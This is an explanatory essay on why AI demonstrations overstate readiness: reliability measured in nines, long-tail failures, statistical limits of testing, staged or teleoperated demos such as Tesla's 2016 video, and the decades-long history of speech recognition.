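# The gap between AI demonstrations and dependable products, and the long tail of rare failures

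## What is the gap between a demonstration and a dependable product?

AI systems have often looked nearly finished in demonstrations and then taken years, sometimes decades, to become products that people could rely on. Speech recognition, machine translation and self-driving cars all followed roughly this pattern, and general-purpose robots are still in the middle of it. The gap is between a system that has done a task in front of an audience and one that does it every day for strangers, with whatever inputs they provide. The next example may be agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. Researchers disagree about whether agents face this gap and, if so, how wide it is.

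In a demonstration, or demo, a system's makers choose the cases, conditions or recorded takes that people see. For example, a salesman might run a vacuum cleaner over dry cereal on the shop's own carpet. In deployment, people who did not build the system use it regularly, on whatever cases arise. The same vacuum cleaner must then handle dog hair, wet leaves and loose cables in ten thousand homes.

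Reliability is how dependably a system does its task across repeated runs and changing conditions, whereas capability is whether it can do the task at all. An old car that reaches motorway speed but starts only four mornings in five is capable but unreliable. Engineers often count reliability in nines, where each nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. A commuter train that runs on time on 90% of working days (one nine) is late about once a fortnight. At 99% (two nines) it is late two or three times a year, and at 99.9% (three nines) about once in four years. A passenger who rides once and arrives on time can't tell which of these rates the train has.

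Many of the failures that remain in a good system come from the long tail, the large number of situations that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of cases. Most requests at a hotel's front desk concern keys, towels and checkout times. But on any given day somebody has locked a passport in a broken safe or found a swarm of bees on the balcony, and the next day's unusual request will be different. If a thousand different situations each turn up once in ten thousand cases, together they account for a tenth of all cases. A system that handles none of them can't exceed 90% reliability, however well it does on everything else.

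A maker can make rare failures easier to manage in two ways. One is to narrow the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Dishwasher manuals, for example, exclude cast iron and fine crystal. The other is to provide a human fallback, a person who checks the output or takes over the cases the system cannot handle, as an attendant does at a supermarket's self-checkout tills. Either approach can turn a mediocre system into a useful product. Both also make success rates hard to interpret, since "99% successful" means little unless the reader knows the domain and how much human help the system had.

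### What a flawless run proves

An honest demonstration proves that the system can do the task. If no machine has done the task before, that may be the most important fact about the system. The audience still doesn't know how often or on which cases it succeeds, how much money and preparation it needs, or how much help it gets from people out of sight.

The first of these unknowns, how often the system fails, is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a customer watches a robot load a dishwasher ten times without a failure. If the robot's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. At the usual 95% confidence level, the customer can rule out any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The borderline value satisfies (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so 1 − *p* is about 0.74 and *p* is about 0.26. Ten perfect runs therefore can't rule out a failure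 rate as high as about 26%.

So ten flawless runs in a row are still compatible with a robot that fails about one time in four. The robot may well be far better than that, but ten runs are too few to show it. The customer would have to see 29 flawless runs to rule out a failure rate above 10%, and so establish even the first nine. A promotional video usually shows a single flawless run, which rules out only failure rates above 95%.

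Even this calculation favors the company, because it assumes that the ten runs are a fair sample of what the customer will get at home. If all ten used the same plates in the same kitchen, the 26% bound applies only to those plates in that kitchen, and not to a wine glass, for example.

### How makers select and assist demonstrations

The calculation also assumes that the audience saw every attempt, which a video doesn't guarantee. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a robot video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to exclude whatever the robot can't yet handle, with editing that makes the robot look faster and steadier than it is. A robot that fails 99 times in 100 has about a 63% chance of producing at least one perfect take in a hundred tries, and more takes raise that chance further.

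Tesla's self-driving video of October 2016 is unusually well documented because one of the company's engineers later described under oath how the team made it. The video showed a Model X driving on side streets and a highway and through a parking lot without error (Carpenter, 2023, *Did Tesla’s Autopilot claims cross the line?*). A man sat behind the wheel and never touched it. An opening caption stated that he was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Elon Musk, the chief executive, promoted the video on Twitter with the words "no human input at all".

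The engineer was Ashok Elluswamy, director of software for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He testified in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Reuters obtained the transcript, and KSL published the Reuters report as *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*. Elluswamy said the team had chosen the route beforehand, from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, and used 3D mapping of it. He said drivers took control during test runs, and a test car hit a fence while trying to park itself. When the lawyer asked whether the video showed what a production car could do at the time, he answered, "It does not." In deposition excerpts reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he said the version of Autopilot on sale that November could not start moving in response to a green light. He said the video's purpose was "to portray what was possible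 to build into the system".

A public filing gives some idea of how many attempts the film took. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, which are times when a human driver has to take over. Tesla reported 182 of them in 550 miles for 2016. Harris writes in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that all but a handful came from four cars over one long weekend in October, "possibly during the filming of a promotional video". The Drive's *Former Tesla Employees Say 2016 'Full Self-Driving' Video Was Staged* uses the same filing to calculate a rate of about one disengagement every 2.9 miles between 14 and 17 October, just before the release.

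As a rough illustration, if takeovers had come at random at that rate, a six-mile drive would have had none about 13% of the time. A crew that drove it twenty times could expect two or three clean takes. The real route and number of takes may have been different, and the weather was unfavorable. Consumer Watchdog's *In The Self Driving Car Race, Waymo Looks To Be Way Out* says Tesla drove nearly all of its miles that year during a rainy three-day span, mainly to get advertising footage. Harris also points out that each company counted disengagements in its own way, so the figure is a poor way to compare Tesla with its rivals, though it is more useful for understanding how the video was made.

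Electrek's *Here’s the real story behind Tesla’s ‘staged’ self-driving video* (2023) defends the video. It agrees that Tesla ran the route many times until the system completed it without a takeover, and that the car needed custom software and maps. But it argues that the footage was unedited, that the car did drive itself in that take, and that Tesla was showing what it planned to build. These points seem right, and the film was decent evidence that Tesla's prototype could drive that route. But the caption said the man in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, when drivers had been taking over every few miles that weekend because the car needed them to. A viewer who believed the caption would have badly underestimated the failure rate.

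Remote operation can mislead an audience even at a live event. At a Tesla showcase in October 2024, prototypes of the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that employees stationed elsewhere oversaw many of those interactions, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg. The robots did walk on their own. One that was tending bar told a guest that a human was assisting it, but Elon Musk did not mention this in his webcast remarks, and the investor Gene Munster said afterwards that he had been "fooled". A year later, the robotics company 1X opened preorders for Neo, a $20,000 home robot that it called ready for consumers. Fortune (2025) reported that Neo did none of its tasks autonomously in a trial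 with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter.

Even an accurate demonstration can lead viewers to overestimate what a machine can do. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica for *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that a robot arm doing a dance move may just seem cool, while a humanoid doing the same move invites more misleading assumptions. People who can dance can generally also carry a tray and climb stairs, but a robot that can dance may not be able to do either.

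### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave the best-known recent statement of the problem. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why it had taken a decade to get from impressive demos to cars that drive passengers around. Karpathy replied that the job was still nowhere near done, and then pointed out how early the demos had come. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014 a friend at what is now Waymo took him on a demo ride around Palo Alto, and the drive was so good that he thought the product was very close.

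He explained the delay as a "march of nines". When a demo works 90% of the time, he told Patel, "that's just the first nine", and a second, third, fourth and fifth may have to follow. He said that "every single nine is the same amount of work", and estimated that Tesla got through two or three of them in his five years there.

If that is correct, a demo makes the remaining work look much smaller than it is. A system that succeeds nine times in ten is only one fifth finished if the product needs five nines, though it looks 90% finished. Progress will also seem to slow down even if the team adds nines at a steady rate. Out of every thousand tasks, the second nine removes 90 failures and the third removes nine, so the same effort brings a tenth as much visible improvement.

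Karpathy limited the claim to work in which failure has serious consequences. He exempted much of what he calls vibe coding, in which people casually have a model write software and little depends on the result. He argued that production software is in the same category as driving, because one mistake can open a security hole and leak millions of people's personal data. Patel objected to the comparison, and Karpathy granted that anything purely digital is far easier to change and spread than anything that touches the physical world.

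This is an experienced engineer's rule of thumb. Karpathy offered no measurements of effort per nine, and he wasn't sure how many nines his own team had gained ("I don't know what it is"). His opinion of agents has also changed since then. In early 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" 2025 and basically have worked since, with "a number of asterisks" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In a later interview, excerpted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said he could not remember when he had last corrected one. These remarks don't settle how many nines the agents have. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 tasks in a row without an error, and a user who has stopped correcting an agent may also have stopped checking it.

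Arguments about AI risk depend heavily on whether the march of nines holds for agents. Patel called the speed at which AI gets deployed, and how valuable it is early on, "potentially the most important question in the world right now". If the march holds, powerful AI will spread through hospitals, banks and government offices more slowly than its demonstrations suggest, and regulators and safety researchers will have longer to find its faults while people still check its work. If it doesn't, an impressive demo is a fairly good guide to what will soon be in use, and they will have much less time. Even a slow march would leave some risks, because companies can deploy a system at one nine if a competitor has, and an attacker who can try again after each failure may need only one attempt in ten to work.

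## Why does each further step in reliability cost so much?

Each extra "nine" of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in the failure rate, usually takes more work than the last, although Karpathy's "march of nines" treats them all as equal work. To gain a nine, a team has to make its system handle rarer situations, find the faults behind rarer failures, and convince others that failures have become rarer. Each of these jobs can take ten times as much work for the next nine as for the last one, and sometimes much more.

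### Covering rare situations

Imagine that the designers of a delivery robot could list every situation it will ever meet, from the most common to the least. In many lists of this kind, such as counts of the words in a library, frequency falls roughly as a power of rank: the *i*-th most common item has a frequency proportional to *i*^(−*a*). A larger *a* means a thinner tail. If the robot handles the *K* most common situations perfectly and fails in all the others, its failure rate is the sum of the frequencies beyond *K*. When *a* is greater than 1, an integral gives a good approximation to that sum:

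Σ *i*^(−*a*) for *i* > *K* ≈ ∫ *x*^(−*a*) d*x* from *K* to ∞ = *K*^(1−*a*) / (*a* − 1)

So the failure rate falls as *K*^(1−*a*), and the designers must multiply *K* by 10^(1/(*a*−1)) to cut it tenfold. That multiplier is 10 when *a* = 2 and 100 when *a* = 1.5. The table gives the approximate number of situations the robot has to handle in each case.

| Share of cases covered | Situations needed if *a* = 2 | Situations needed if *a* = 1.5 |
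|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 59 |
| 99% | 60 | 5,900 |
| 99.9% | 610 | 590,000 |
| 99.99% | 6,100 | 59 million |

A team that writes a separate rule for each situation could reach four nines in the first case with a lot of patience, but would probably give up after two in the second. Nobody knows the value of *a* for city driving or office work, which is one reason forecasts of when a product will be ready can be wrong by many years.

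Karpathy's rule that every nine takes equal work could hold if the tail is thinner than a power law. If each situation were half as common as the one before it, every nine would require handling three or four more situations. The rule could also hold if the team handles many situations at once. For example, engineers could teach a car to notice anything solid in its lane, which would cover thousands of rare objects, instead of teaching it to recognize a mattress on the highway, then a ladder, then a sofa. With *a* = 2, the rule holds if each year's methods cover ten times as many situations as the previous year's.

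In the interview, Patel and Karpathy disagreed about whether today's models generalize that well. Patel raised the common objection that self-driving teams spent much of their decade on robust perception and common sense, and that current models get these from general training. Such a model would have some idea what a person waving in the road wants, even without having trained on that case. Karpathy wasn't sure how much came "for free", and said the models still had many gaps.

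Measurements of how error falls with training data offer some evidence that high reliability is hard to reach by adding data alone. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained models for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition on data sets of increasing size. Error fell as a power of the amount of data, a relationship now called a scaling law. For images and speech the exponent was around 0.3, so cutting error tenfold would take about 2,000 times as much data. Better model designs lowered the error at every size of data set but didn't seem to change the exponent. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that doubling a language model's training data cut its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, by only about 6%.

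A long tail would produce curves of this shape. After seeing *n* random cases, a learner has typically met the situations with frequencies above about 1/*n*, which are roughly the *n*^(1/*a*) most common ones. Substituting that number for *K* gives an error that falls as *n*^(−(*a*−1)/*a*). For *a* = 1.5 the exponent is one third, close to what Hestness's group measured, and each additional nine of reliability takes 1,000 times as much data. Marcus Hutter analyzed a similar toy model in 2021. The match with the measured exponent may be a coincidence, since other mechanisms also produce power laws.

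These laws describe what happens when a team collects more data of the same kind and keeps its method. Teams usually also search their logs for cases the system got wrong and train on those, which is much more efficient than waiting for random data to include them. Loss is also a poor measure of failure. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because it can't predict the next word with certainty, and a small drop in loss sometimes makes the difference between failing at a task and doing it well.

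### Finding the faults that remain

A team can deliberately train on its system's failures only after it has found them, and the rarer a failure is, the longer it takes to find. The classic evidence comes from a 1984 study of ordinary software by Ed Adams of IBM. He traced several years of reported failures in nine of the company's most widely used products to their origins, and estimated how often an average user would run into each fault. His figures, reproduced in Cobb and Mills (1990), *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, show that about a third of the faults were so rare that a given user would meet each of them once in 5,000 years. IBM could see these faults because it had so many customers. Across 5,000 installations, a fault that rare appears about once a year.

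The most common 1.4% of the faults accounted for 53.7% of the failures that a typical user would see, and the rarest 61.6% accounted for 2.9%. By these figures, IBM would have had to repair roughly the most active sixth of the faults to remove 90% of the failures, and about two thirds of them, or four times as many, to remove 99%. The proportions were nearly identical across the nine products, which is surprising for programs as different as an operating system and a Cobol compiler.

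Cobb and Mills used these figures to argue for testing software on a random sample of realistic uses. They calculated that this lengthens the average time between failures 21 times as efficiently as testing every path through the program. They were promoting a development method built around such tests, but their reasoning is sound because realistic use reveals the common faults first. Once those are fixed, the remaining faults are rarer and take longer to find.

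Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example of the slowdown from tests of a command-and-control system. At the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and a statistical model estimated the average wait for the next failure at 289 units. At the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimated wait was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. If that trend had continued, a tenfold improvement, or one more nine, would have taken about 80 times as much testing.

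How bad can this get? Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, found an upper limit that doesn't depend on how common each fault is. If a program starts with *N* faults, then after *t* hours of use its expected failure rate is at most *N*/(*e*·*t*), where *e* is about 2.718. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, give the proof in a few lines:

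1. A fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per hour has a probability of *e*^(−λ*t*) of staying hidden for *t* hours. Its expected contribution to later failures is therefore λ*e*^(−λ*t*) per hour.
2. This contribution is small for a very active fault, which the team has almost certainly found and repaired, and small for a very quiet one, which hardly ever strikes. Its derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λ*t*)*e*^(−λ*t*), which is zero at λ = 1/*t*.
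3. The worst possible fault thus strikes, on average, once in the time that the program has run so far. It contributes 1/(*e*·*t*), and *N* faults together contribute at most *N*/(*e*·*t*).

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the worst case is one failure every 272 hours. After 100,000 hours it is one every 2,718 hours, so guaranteeing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as much use. Meeting a requirement of one failure in a billion hours could take up to about 42,000 years of prior use, even with a single fault.

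The proof assumes that users keep using the program the same way, and that the team repairs every fault the first time it causes a failure, without adding new ones. If each fault causes three failures before the engineers understand it, the limit is three times as high. The limit is also pessimistic, because the proof assigns every fault the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, argue that fault rates in real programs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits Adams's data better than his own formula. For complex software, that makes the limit two or three times lower, but a tenfold improvement in the guarantee still takes ten times as much use.

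A harder problem with applying the limit to a self-driving car or an agent is that *N*, the number of faults, has no obvious value. Engineers can estimate it for a conventional program from the program's length. A neural network has no lines of code to count, and new ways to fail will keep appearing if new kinds of situation do.

But a company with ten times as many users gets ten times the exposure in the same number of months, provided that the users report failures and tolerate them. This gives a shipped product a large advantage over one that stays in the laboratory, so its maker has a reason to ship early.

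Each nine can take the equal work Karpathy describes and still need more exposure than the last, if work means only the hours spent on repairs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, fits a curve to an experiment in which researchers removed faults one by one from a small set of programs. For the first program, each repair on the fitted curve removes about three quarters of the remaining failure rate, so every nine takes the same one or two repairs. But each fault takes about four times as long to appear as the one before it. On this curve, reaching the reliability that a flight-control system needs would take 23 repairs, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The fit rests on six data points, and the last three repairs did much less than the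 curve suggests, so the real wait could be even longer.

### Proving that failures are rare

A team that has made its system reliable enough still has to show that it is. The dishwasher calculation in the previous section extends to any number of runs. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *np* = −ln 0.05, or almost exactly 3. So after *n* runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. Showing 99.9% reliability, or three nines, therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and each further nine takes ten times as many. A task made up of many steps needs more nines at each step than it does overall.

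To have a good chance of proving 99.9% reliability at the first attempt, with 3,000 failure-free trials, a company needs to build a system that is about 99.99% reliable. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure, while one that fails once in 10,000 has about a 74% chance. If a single failure does occur, the company needs about 4,700 trials in total to prove the same reliability.

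A few thousand trials of a chatbot are cheap, but the failures that matter most for self-driving cars are deaths, and American drivers kill so few people per mile that showing a machine to be equally safe takes an enormous distance. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, starts from the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by the end of 2015, which by the same rule excluded only fatality rates more than about 200 times the human one.

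The number of test miles needed depends heavily on which failures one counts. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car does no worse, and a test fleet can drive that far. But this would reveal little about deaths unless injury and death rates rise and fall together. A self-driving car could easily have far fewer minor crashes than human drivers and still occasionally make a terrible mistake.

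Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure their fatality rate to within 20%, assuming it was about the same as the human rate. An observer would need to see about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list, in a December 2025 message headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepted the arithmetic but asked why anyone would use only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover the 275 million miles in a little over five months.

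A larger fleet would reduce the number of years needed, but not the number of miles. Few companies can put 100,000 cars on the road before they have a product to sell, so most of the evidence has to come from use by customers. Waymo's driverless cars have now driven a distance of the same order as RAND's 275 million miles, largely while carrying passengers. RAND's conclusion that test-driving can't establish safety *before* release has held up.

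*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes estimates by RAND, Volvo and the driver-assistance company Mobileye that it would take billions of miles to prove an improvement over human drivers. All three used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula for zero failures.

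### Where testing runs out

Other industries reached this limit decades earlier. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of such a failure from one critical system, and each aircraft has several.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A single copy of the system would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would take 114 years. Testing faster than real time helps only when the system handles few inputs per hour. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time for a single copy falls to 1.3 years. But a flight controller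 handles ten or more inputs every second, so tests at that speed would save no time. Somebody also has to work out whether each answer was right.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They asked what a person with no previous opinion of a program should believe after watching it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. Under one standard way to represent such ignorance, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. To be even 50% confident of a billion hours without a failure, this person would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without one, so anyone who claims that much confidence after a short test must be relying mostly on what they believed beforehand.

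A developer's record can't give enough confidence that a new system will be ultra-reliable. If a company's methods have produced ten ultra-reliable systems out of ten, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the eleventh will also succeed at 11/12. A one in twelve chance of falling short is far too high when the target is one failure in a billion hours, and few companies have ten such successes to cite.

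None of this rules out extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew the switches were this reliable because very many copies had been in use for a long time, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody could have known it beforehand.

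### Why an update weakens the old evidence

These calculations are valid only if the system stays the same while people count its failures. Software companies change their systems constantly, often because they have just found a fault. A repair can introduce a new fault, possibly one much worse than the fault it removed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the only sure way to rule this out by observation is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure.

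Fixing one problem in a program can introduce another. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the failures he studied to earlier attempts to fix other problems. He also found that in some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next repair was about as likely to reduce the program's reliability as to improve it.

If a company's cars drive 10 million miles a month and receive new software every month, they will have driven more than a billion miles after ten years, but no version of the software will have been used for more than 10 million. Even if nobody dies during a version's month of use, its miles alone rule out only fatality rates above 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. Miles driven on earlier versions are also evidence, because the new version resembles the old one, but how much they count is a matter of judgment. Littlewood and Strigini knew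 of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

With conventional software, engineers can identify the lines they changed and argue that the rest works as before, but retraining a neural network can change every number in it. The company should run the new model on all its saved cases, but those are only the cases it already knows about. A cautious company could make small changes and leave each version in service long enough to build up a record, but it would then be slower to repair known faults, and people might be hurt by them in the meantime.

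Changing how a product is used has a similar effect, even if the software stays the same. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo show how to adjust a test result when the mix of cases in service differs from the mix in the tests. In a simple case, a robot has made 3,000 flawless deliveries, 300 of them in the rain. If its owner moves it to a city where it rains every day, only the 300 wet runs are directly relevant, and its proven reliability drops by one nine, from above 99.9% to above 99%.

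### What simulation and safety arguments can replace

Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials. A company can safely simulate a child running out from behind a parked van ten thousand times in an afternoon, with different light, speeds and distances. Engineers can test the dangerous situations they already know about with much less waiting for them to happen on the road, and they can rerun the whole collection after every update.

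Looking back at their argument two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. But they argued that the results are still in doubt unless the simulated world is accurate and the program that marks the answers marks them correctly. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something fatal, then no number of simulated miles can justify more than 99% confidence that the car is safe. Simulation is weakest on situations that nobody has thought of, and those are a large part of the long tail. Agents that work only on computers are easier to test, since a test can use the real software and run thousands of times at little cost. Their answers still have to be marked, though, which is hard when the task is to write a good legal brief.

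Engineers also build structured safety arguments, which combine tests with other reasons to trust a design. Redundancy is the most appealing of these reasons, but it helps less than it would if failures were independent. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases would then fail together only once in a million. In experiments, programs that separate teams wrote for the same job failed together less often than one program fails alone, but much more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard and both programs tend to fail on them. Two neural networks with similar training data would probably share even more of their failures.

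A mathematical proof can replace testing for the property it covers, but it applies only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. An engineer could prove that a car always brakes when its software detects a pedestrian, and the car would still hit a pedestrian the software failed to detect.

Strong evidence that a program has no faults would be more useful than almost any amount of testing. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if there is a 90% chance that a small program is perfect, and otherwise it has one fault, then after a period of testing it has at least a 97.5% chance of surviving another period of the same length. Someone with no previous opinion would put that chance at 50%. This approach could work for a simple emergency shutdown program, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify a 90% chance of perfection for a neural network that drives a car.

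Designers can also reduce how reliable the complicated part needs to be. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, British nuclear guidelines never let a plant's designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the required reliability. Some people have since cited the two researchers as the source of a universal limit at about that level. In 2011 they denied having proposed one, and said that what testers can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

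Where the evidence still falls short, they saw two honest choices. One is not to deploy the system. The other is to accept a less demanding requirement, at least in the system's early years, and decide openly how much risk the public should bear while evidence accumulates.

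## Why did speech recognition take decades to become dependable?

In 1952, engineers at Bell Labs built a machine that recognized spoken digits, but consumers had to wait until 1997 for software that could take general dictation at a normal speaking pace. Even then, they had to train it on their own voices and correct its mistakes. In between, several research groups demonstrated recognizers to audiences, and each worked well because its makers controlled something that varies in ordinary speech, such as who was talking or which words they could use.

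Researchers compare recognizers by their word error rate, or WER. They line up the machine's transcript with what the speaker really said and count the substituted words (*S*), the deleted words (*D*) and the inserted words (*I*). If the speaker said *N* words, then

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Suppose a caller says "book a table for two at eight", which is seven words, and the software writes "book the table for two eight tonight". It has substituted "the" for "a", dropped "at" and inserted "tonight", so the word error rate (WER) is 3/7, or 43%. A restaurant could still take that booking correctly. If the software's only mistake were writing "nine" instead of "eight", the WER would be 14%, but the booking would be an hour too late.

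### Machines that worked under fixed conditions

The 1952 machine, usually called Audrey, split the sound of a digit into two frequency bands, tracked the main frequency in each, and chose the closest of ten stored patterns. *Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (Davis, Biddulph and Balashek, 1952) reported that it got 97% to 99% of digits right after engineers had adjusted the circuit to the speaker. Without the adjustment, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%, according to Lindgren's 1965 survey, *Machine recognition of human language*. If errors were independent, a machine that got 98% of digits right would transcribe a seven-digit phone number correctly about 87% of the time, and one that got 55% right would do so less than 2% of the time.

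IBM showed its Shoebox to the press in 1961 and at the Seattle World's Fair in 1962. It recognized sixteen words: the ten digits and six commands, such as "plus" and "total". Its inventor, William Dersch, read out a sum, and the machine typed each word and used an adding machine to calculate the answer. According to *Speech recognition*, IBM's own history of the device, reporters looked forward to pilots giving voice commands and cashiers serving customers faster. The history gives no error rate, and the demonstration used the inventor's own voice.

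Until the mid-1950s, Lindgren writes, researchers expected that once they could break sound into its basic parts, a larger vocabulary would only require a larger machine. They then found that the same sounds varied greatly in continuous speech, both between speakers and with a single speaker's mood. In 1965, machines still could not handle continuous speech.

In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency began funding a five-year effort to build a system that could follow connected speech from many speakers, using a 1,000-word vocabulary. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, met the goals in 1976. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reported a word error rate of 3% on a 1,011-word task and a wrong interpretation 5% of the time. But users had to follow a fixed grammar for retrieving documents, which greatly reduced the number of words that could come next.

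The table shows how errors rose in several systems when researchers relaxed a condition. Hearsay-I and Hearsay-II were Harpy's sister projects. The last row comes from *Context-dependent acoustic subword modeling for connected digit recognition* (Lee, Chou and colleagues, 1993). Bell Labs researchers were still working on digits then, 41 years after Audrey.

| What changed | System | Errors before | Errors after |
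|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker the machine was not tuned to | Audrey, digits | 1–3% | 40–50% |
| Twenty speakers, with no tuning | Harpy, digits | 2% | 7% |
| Telephone input as well | Harpy, digits | 7% | up to 11% |
| A range of tasks instead of chess | Hearsay-I | 7% | 45% |
| A more complex grammar | Hearsay-II | 16% of sentences | 42% of sentences |
| Telephone-network recordings instead of a standard test set | Bell Labs, strings of digits | under 1% of strings | over 5% of strings |

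### Dictation and phone assistants

Dragon Systems' first dictation program for personal computers, sold in 1990, made users pause after every word. According to *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* (Spicer, 2021), its 1997 successor, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, needed no pauses and could take down 100 words a minute. But correcting errors slowed dictation considerably. In a 1999 study at IBM, Clare-Marie Karat and colleagues asked 24 people to copy text using three programs of this generation. Including time spent fixing errors, participants averaged about 14 words a minute by voice and 33 by keyboard.

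Apple put its assistant Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Google and Microsoft offered similar voice search. The phones sent the sound to remote servers, so the companies could use far more computing power than a phone had and collect huge numbers of recordings for training. Google announced a word error rate of 4.9% in 2017, down from 8.5% a year earlier, according to the technology site Built In. An assistant can be useful even with a fairly high error rate, because users see at once when it has, for example, set the wrong alarm, and can try again.

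### The claims of human parity

In October 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers on a standard test of recorded phone calls. The test has two parts. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives choose their own topics. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported a word error rate of 5.8% for the system and 5.9% for the transcribers on Switchboard, and 11.0% and 11.3% on CallHome.

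IBM disputed the human figures five months later. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) hired three transcribers, had a fourth check their work, and took the lowest error rates, which were 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own system scored 5.5% and 10.3%. Microsoft had included the recordings in a contractor's normal weekly work, while IBM's transcribers knew the rules and listened several times, so the two companies measured different kinds of human performance.

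The choice matters less for CallHome, where all three of IBM's transcribers (with error rates between 6.9% and 8.7%) did better than its machine even before the fourth person's check. On Switchboard the machine beat two of the three at that stage, but it had an advantage because 36 of the 40 test speakers also appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. It was therefore fair to claim parity for polite phone calls between strangers, most of whose voices the machines had trained on. On CallHome's family calls, the machine still made about 50% more errors than the best transcriber.

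### Failures that the averages hid

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The difference was much larger among the worst transcripts. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the Black speakers' clips produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

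The researchers attributed the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers to the acoustic models, which match sounds to words, because the gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases. They recommended training on more varied speech. Vocabulary didn't cause the gap, since the systems' word lists covered 98% to 99% of what each group said. Grammar probably didn't either, because publicly available language models, which predict the next word, did slightly better on the Black speakers' sentences. The study had few speakers, and the Black speakers in Rochester, New York, who used fewer features of African American Vernacular English, had error rates close to those of the white Californians.

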